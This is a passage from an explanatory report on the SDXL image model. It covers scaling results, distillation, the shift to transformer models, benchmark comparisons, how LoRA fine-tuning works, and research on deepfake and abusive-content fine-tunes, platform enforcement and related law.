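The corresponding formula for model size is S = 0.77 · N^0.11. The paper gives N in millions of parameters, but that unit must be a mistake, because SDXL's U-Net (N = 2,390) would then have a predicted score of 1.81, which is impossible. With N in billions, the formula predicts 0.85, close to the measured 0.84. It still fits smaller models badly, predicting 0.76 for version 2's U-Net, which had already scored 0.81 after 250,000 steps.

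### Smaller models and fewer steps

A larger network also uses more compute to generate each image. Mei, Tu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Bigger is not Always Better* which model size is best for a fixed amount of sampling compute. They trained a dozen versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, from 39 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 600 million image-text pairs. When every model used 50 sampling steps, the largest had the best FID.

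The models' ranking changed when Mei and colleagues gave each one the same total computation. They counted one step of the standard 866-million-parameter model as one unit. With a budget of three units, the standard model can take three steps and the 83-million-parameter model about 23, but the largest can't complete one, because each of its steps requires 5.17 units. The 83-million-parameter model had the best FID at this budget. Small models kept their advantage at low budgets with all three samplers tested, but large models produced better detail once the budget allowed enough steps.

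These results apply only partly to SDXL. Mei and colleagues changed only the width of the U-Net, which Li and colleagues found to be the less efficient way to enlarge it. Mei's group also used FID and CLIP scores instead of human raters, and those scores did not reflect people's preference for SDXL.

Distillation is another way to save computation, which keeps the large network but trains it to need fewer steps. A copy of the model, called the student, learns to produce in one or a few steps what the original, the teacher, produces in many. Training with squared error alone would make the student's single-step images blurry, so SDXL Turbo, which Stability AI released in November 2023, combines two training signals. One rewards the student for matching the teacher's prediction. The other comes from an additional network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Blur is easy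 for this network to detect, so the student learns to avoid it.

SDXL Turbo works without guidance and runs the U-Net one to four times per image, instead of 100. Its overall GenEval score is the same as SDXL's, 0.55. It scores higher on counting (0.49 against 0.39) but lower on position (0.10 against 0.15) and colour attribution (0.18 against 0.23). GenEval doesn't measure variety or fine detail, so distillation may have reduced either without affecting the score.

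Mei and colleagues also distilled their own models, which improved FID at four steps for every model size. But with a sampling budget of seven or eight units, the undistilled 83-million-parameter model still did about as well as the distilled 866-million-parameter one.

### How transformers replaced the U-Net

Podell and colleagues found "no immediate benefit" from transformer-based networks in brief trials, but expected that careful tuning would eventually make them scale. The U-Net still did better in Li and colleagues' controlled tests a year later. After 250,000 training steps, version 2's U-Net had a TIFA score of 0.80, while a transformer with about the same number of parameters had 0.78. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the U-Net's built-in assumptions about images. A convolution combines neighbouring positions from the start, but a transformer has to learn which positions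 matter to each other. The transformers in their tests did improve steadily with size.

Esser and colleagues at Stability AI switched from a U-Net to a transformer in Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024. Their network cuts the latent into patches of 2×2 positions and joins them with the prompt's vectors in one sequence. Image and text draw information from each other in every block, each with its own weights, whereas in SDXL's cross-attention the image positions draw on text vectors that stay fixed. On a public dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, this network beat two simpler transformers and a hybrid of transformer and U-Net. The hybrid learned faster at first, but by the end one of the simpler transformers had overtaken it too. An early test can therefore favour a U-Net-like design that later falls behind, as may have happened in SDXL's brief trials.

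Stable Diffusion 3 also changed how training adds noise. It uses rectified flow, which mixes the clean latent x0 and the noise ε along a straight line:

x = (1 − t) · x0 + t · ε

At t = 1 the input is pure noise, whereas in SDXL's training even the noisiest input kept traces of the image that revealed its brightness. A straight path also suits sampling with few steps, because a sampler that moves in straight lines makes smaller errors on it. Esser and colleagues compared 61 variants of the training method. Rectified flows that trained more often on intermediate noise levels did best, but plain rectified flow ranked below the older noise-prediction method. The new autoencoder's latent has 16 values per position instead of 4, which raised PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 25.1 to 28.6.

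With this design, Esser and colleagues scaled the network to 8 billion parameters. The error on held-out images fell smoothly as the models grew, with no sign of levelling off, and models with lower error also did better on GenEval and with human raters. Larger models lost less when sampled in fewer steps. Going from 50 steps to 5 reduced the CLIP score by 4.3% for a 15-block model and by 2.7% for the 38-block one. This doesn't contradict Mei and colleagues' finding, because each step of the larger model takes many times more compute.

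Size explains only part of Stable Diffusion 3's lead over SDXL. A Stable Diffusion 3 model with 2 billion parameters, fewer than SDXL's U-Net has, scored 0.62 on GenEval at 512×512 pixels, compared with SDXL's 0.55. It was also trained on better captions and used an additional T5 encoder, so the gain can't all be attributed to the transformer. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 at the same resolution. Further training on human preferences between pairs of images raised its score to 0.71, and increasing the resolution to 1024×1024 raised it to 0.74.

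### SDXL against the models of 2025 and 2026

Later open models follow prompts much better than SDXL. In the human evaluation by Kamath and colleagues, SDXL matched 56.6% of the GenEval prompts, compared with 73.1% for FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, and 92.4% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image of 2025. The automatic scores understate this progress, putting Qwen-Image 28 points ahead of SDXL instead of the 36 points found by human judges. The object detector used for those scores was trained on MS-COCO photographs and makes more mistakes on newer models' images.

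*UniSpark* (2026) lists automatic scores for Qwen-Image of 0.76 for position and 0.77 for colour attribution, compared with 0.15 and 0.23 for SDXL. Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, but smaller models have improved too. *Mage-Flow* (2026) gives a GenEval score of 0.83 for FLUX.2-Klein-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and needs only four steps.

The best models now get nearly all GenEval prompts right, so a harder test shows the differences between them better. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reports results on UniGenBench++, which also covers reasoning, layout and written text.

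| Model | Overall | Style | Attributes | Layout | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 39.75 | 87.40 | 44.34 | 29.85 | 1.15 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.39 | 83.90 | 67.84 | 71.83 | 32.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62.99 | 88.60 | 68.59 | 69.03 | 32.76 |

SDXL almost never renders requested text correctly, and its layout score is less than half that of either FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In style, however, it is ahead of FLUX.1-dev and about level with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This fits the controlled experiments, in which captions, text encoders and network design mainly affected how well images matched their prompts.

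Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, credits the field's progress to transformers, better captions and text encoders, better latents, and further training after the main run. Krea 2 is itself an open-weights diffusion transformer. Lee also argues that many recent systems have converged on a narrow range of default looks, a weakness that prompt-following scores don't measure. SDXL is still used in research and as a base for fine-tunes. For example, *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) tests a new sampling method on both SDXL, which represents U-Nets, and a transformer.

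## Fine-tuned versions and misuse after the open release

### The release and its licence

In mid-2023 Stability AI offered the pre-release SDXL 0.9 to researchers who applied with an academic email address, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. The full release followed on 26 July and included the base model, the refiner and the code. Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2023) gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, modify and redistribute SDXL in any field of use.

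An attachment to the licence forbids uses such as breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing people and spreading personal information that could harm someone. It doesn't forbid sexual images as such. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass the same restrictions on to its users. Stability AI reserved the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". But SDXL runs on a private computer without any contact with the company, so although the restrictions can support legal action, they can't stop anyone from running the model.

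Podell and colleagues argued for openness because outsiders can't verify a closed model's performance, reproduce its results, build on it or examine its biases impartially. Releasing SDXL's weights and code addresses most of these problems, but Stability AI kept the training data internal. Researchers can therefore test SDXL for bias but can't trace a bias to the images that caused it. They also can't check whose pictures Stability AI used or how much sexual material it removed before training.

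### How a LoRA changes the model

Instead of retraining all of SDXL, many people customise it by training a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches the model a style, a character or a person. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models, because storing a retrained copy of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters for every task would have been far too expensive. The method also works in SDXL's U-Net because its attention layers multiply their inputs by large matrices.

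Let W be one of these matrices and x its input. The layer normally outputs Wx. With a LoRA, it outputs

h = Wx + BAx

Training leaves W frozen and changes only A and B. Suppose W is a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, matching the width of SDXL's coarsest level, and the LoRA has rank 16. A then reduces the input from 1,280 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 1,280. A and B each contain 16 × 1,280 = 20,480 numbers, so training adjusts 40,960 numbers instead of the 1,638,400 in W. The low rank limits what the LoRA can do, because BA can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, but this is often enough for a single character or style.

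The method also saves memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the usual training algorithms keep running averages of each trained parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and that a LoRA needs these only for its own parameters. At three stored numbers per trained parameter and four bytes per number, full training of SDXL's 2.6-billion-parameter U-Net would take about 31 GB. Training one-fortieth as many parameters would take less than 1 GB, plus the frozen weights and the memory for processing images.

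After training, software can add the LoRA update BA to the original weights W once, and the model then runs as fast as before. The LoRA file contains only the small matrices B and A, so it is easy to share. Because BA is a correction to one particular W, a LoRA for SDXL may work on a close relative of SDXL but won't fit a model with a different architecture.

Stability AI promoted custom LoRAs when it announced SDXL. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 text-to-image model launches with built-in fine-tuning feature*, the company also introduced a trial feature at launch that could adapt SDXL to a specific person or product from as few as five images.

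### Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI

Some developers retrained the whole network on large collections of drawings. Three of the resulting models, Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI, became bases for further fine-tuning. Model-sharing sites list the three separately from SDXL, according to *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of image models on these sites.

A developer known as AstraliteHeart released the SDXL version of Pony in early 2024, after training it on about 2.6 million pictures of cartoon, anime and animal characters, some of them sexually explicit. Later that year, the Korean company OnomaAI released Illustrious, which it trained on pictures from Danbooru, an image board whose users tag drawings in detail by character, clothing and pose. The paper *Illustrious* (2024) attributes slow progress in generating illustrations mainly to a lack of large open fine-tunes and to strict requirements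 for datasets. Laxhar Lab then made NoobAI by training an early version of Illustrious further on Danbooru and on e621, a similar board for drawings of animal characters.

Users of Illustrious can write prompts as lists of tags instead of describing the scene in sentences, and a character's name often works if Danbooru has enough drawings of that character. This gives users precise control over subjects that may be rare in the training data of general-purpose models.

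Illustrious and Pony remained popular even after the release of base models that follow ordinary prompts much better. Little direct evidence shows why, but existing LoRAs are probably an important reason, because users who move to FLUX.1 have to give up every add-on made for the SDXL family. Hardware matters too, since FLUX.1-dev's 12 billion parameters take 24 GB at two bytes each, compared with about 7 GB for SDXL's base model and its text encoders.

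### SDXL in research

Researchers also benefit from earlier work built on SDXL. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* compares its sampling method with seven earlier ones, all applied to SDXL. The new method starts from noise that already contains a rough trace of the prompt's content. During sampling, a second model that can interpret images checks the unfinished image for missing or wrong objects, and the sampler goes back a step to correct them.

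A new sampling method raised SDXL's overall GenEval score from 55.9 to 63.4, with the largest gain in counting, from 30.3 to 52.5. The time per image rose from 3.7 to 68.5 seconds. Experiments like this require control over the starting noise and the intermediate latents, which commercial image services rarely allow. SDXL is more useful as a common reference than as a leading model, since even with the new method it scored below the 68.3 that the transformer HunyuanDiT reached with ordinary sampling.

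Download counts roughly indicate how widely people still use SDXL, although they include automated and repeated downloads. In August 2026, three years after release, the page with Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-refiner Model Card* showed 120,911 downloads in the previous month for the refiner, an optional component. The card describes the refiner as intended for research only, although the licence allows many other uses.

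### Models of real people

The methods used to fine-tune SDXL on a cartoon character also work on a real person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to produce deepfakes, which they define as synthetic images of identifiable people made without consent. On Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRAs. One account had uploaded 975 of them, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one.

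In this count, deepfake models are those with the tag, a definition adopted after an initial check found that nearly all of them were meant to produce realistic images of real people. The tag doesn't show that the images were sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but tags are a poor guide to how people used the models because Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people.

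Hawkins and his colleagues then hand-labelled 15,349 fairly popular models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, taken from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models. The researchers did not count SDXL separately from other versions of Stable Diffusion. Selecting models by name may also have missed many built on Pony or Illustrious.

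### Abusive images on one forum

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the finished images and videos people make, which downloads don't show. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 80,366 posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to produce sexual images of particular people. They identified 24,105 abusive items, of which 8,203 were videos.

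The targets were not celebrities in 55.8% of these items. Cui and her co-authors report only 4.7% for earlier research, but much of that research concerned sites that sold or shared material about celebrities. The difference therefore reflects where researchers looked as well as any change in behaviour. On the 4chan board, users name the person they want depicted, and requests for non-celebrities outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one.

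Automated classifiers produced most of these figures. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people was right for 88 of 100 test images, so the exact size of the majority is uncertain. The researchers also counted as abusive every video they could process, after finding that more than 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

Users of the board had shared links to 4,216 fine-tuned models. SDXL was the base for 35.9% of them, more than any other model, followed by Flux with 29.5%. These percentages cover all the linked models, including those that weren't abusive. The publishers had labelled 1,451 of the models as sexual, and 864 of those were LoRAs of specific people. Of the celebrities named in these LoRAs, 98.6% were women.

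The second result comes from a commercial detector that estimates which model produced an image. It classified 36.4% of fully synthetic images of celebrities as SDXL output, compared with 18.2% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many SDXL add-ons for particular celebrities. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, which makes it easier to target someone with few pictures online. The detector's estimates are less certain for fine-tunes, whose images may no longer resemble those of the base model.

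### The larger count of restricted models

Wang, Xu and Lin looked beyond deepfakes. They searched eight sharing sites with 99 keywords taken from the sites' own lists of prohibited or restricted content, and used an AI model to classify the descriptions of what they found. By May 2026 they had 23,947 models advertised for at least one such use. LoRAs made up 95% of them. Of the total, 22,135 named a base model:

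| Base family | Models | Share of those naming a base |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 | 35.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | 4,812 | 21.7% |
| Pony | 4,779 | 21.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 1,844 | 8.3% |
| SDXL | 1,341 | 6.1% |
| NoobAI | 209 | 0.9% |
| All others | 1,233 | 5.6% |

Illustrious and Pony together account for 57%, and SDXL with its three descendants for 64%. These figures don't measure what fraction of SDXL fine-tunes are harmful, because the search targeted restricted content. The total also counts different versions and copies on different sites separately, and sites had copied about 41% of the models from elsewhere.

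The category covers much more than abuse, because a model qualified if any one of seven sites restricted its advertised use. The largest group, with 17,499 models, covers sexualised poses, camera angles and props. Only three of the sites restrict these, and Civitai and Hugging Face are not among them. Much of this group may be legal adult material, often involving fictional characters. A further category, possible copyright infringement, has 9,065 models, some of which are also in the sexual categories. The most serious categories are smaller, with 1,105 models involving minors in sexual contexts and 935 depicting real people.

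The classifier was correct for 90% of a sample that two experts checked. Some of its errors involved warnings. For example, it labeled a developer's request not to use a model for political manipulation as an offer of that service. The search must also have missed models that hide their purpose, so Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound, although models counted by mistake inflate it.

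Researchers generated images with 170 of the fine-tuned models to check whether they could do what their descriptions promised. An AI judge rated the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models averaged 3.42 on prompts in their advertised areas, while the 18 general base models averaged 3.07 on the full set of prompts. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the base models' existing ability to produce harmful images.

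### What sites can do

Sharing sites have rules against deepfakes, but enforcement has been uneven. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, yet Hawkins's group found almost 200 deepfake models there. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models made to depict them. Wang's comparison of policies shows that by 2026, all seven sites with published rules prohibited or restricted the likenesses of real people.

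Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025 in which Civitai users offered the site's virtual currency for models or images. They confirmed that 323 of the requests (7%) were for deepfakes. Some of these were for explicit images, despite the site's ban. The count does not show which base models users worked with or what they later made.

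Active enforcement seems to help. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for sexual images of children, and Hawkins's group found no model on the site designed for photorealistic images of minors. The 1,105 models in Wang's category don't directly contradict this, because that count covers eight sites, includes copies and is not limited to photorealism.

Removing a model from one site often leaves copies elsewhere. Wang's group found 997 models that remained available after their original site had banned them. In Cui's study, nearly all the sexual models shared on the board were on a single third-party site, and 63% of the models shared through that site had disappeared from their original host at least once. Cui's group concludes that sites should focus on checking models before publication. Wang's group proposes that sites share digital fingerprints of banned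 models, which would help them identify exact copies.

Companies that run models for customers can also filter prompts and images. Two such companies offered 3,930 of the models in Wang's survey. In a test on six models, five safety filters detected between 17% and 96% of harmful attempts. Every test prompt was harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the filters would block harmless requests. Company filters don't apply when people run the model on their own computers.

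### Law and training data

The law has changed since Hawkins's group reviewed it in early 2025. The United States then had no federal ban on generating sexual deepfakes, and Britain's Online Safety Act covered sharing them but not making them. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. People on the board that Cui studied obtain images by making such requests.

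A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publication of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of image generators to mark their output as synthetic, which can help identify a deepfake but doesn't prevent harm to the person shown. These American, British and European provisions cover images and the people who make or publish them, so they apply only indirectly to LoRA files. Anonymous users are also hard to identify.

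Developers can also remove sexual images from the training data before they release a model, which makes the base model worse at producing such images, but a fine-tune can restore the ability. In Cui's study, for example, the detector attributed 66.5% of the board's abusive videos to Wan, an open video model whose developers reported filtering out all inappropriate material. Filtering may still have discouraged some users, and nobody knows how many videos they would have made with an unfiltered Wan. Filtering has less effect on deepfakes of people the model never saw in training, because users supply the face.

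### Misuse of closed services

A closed service with millions of users and weak safeguards can also produce abuse on a very large scale, without users having to install a model or train a LoRA. Cui and her co-authors cite an estimate that users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including 23,000 of children. That is some 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 abusive items a day on the 4chan board. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit material on the board, and people who run open models at home need not post what they make.

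The operator of a closed service can respond to misuse by changing the filters for every user at once, suspending accounts and giving records to the police. Stability AI can't do this with the copies of SDXL that people already have. It can stop distributing the model, but it can't withdraw the licence or recall those copies.
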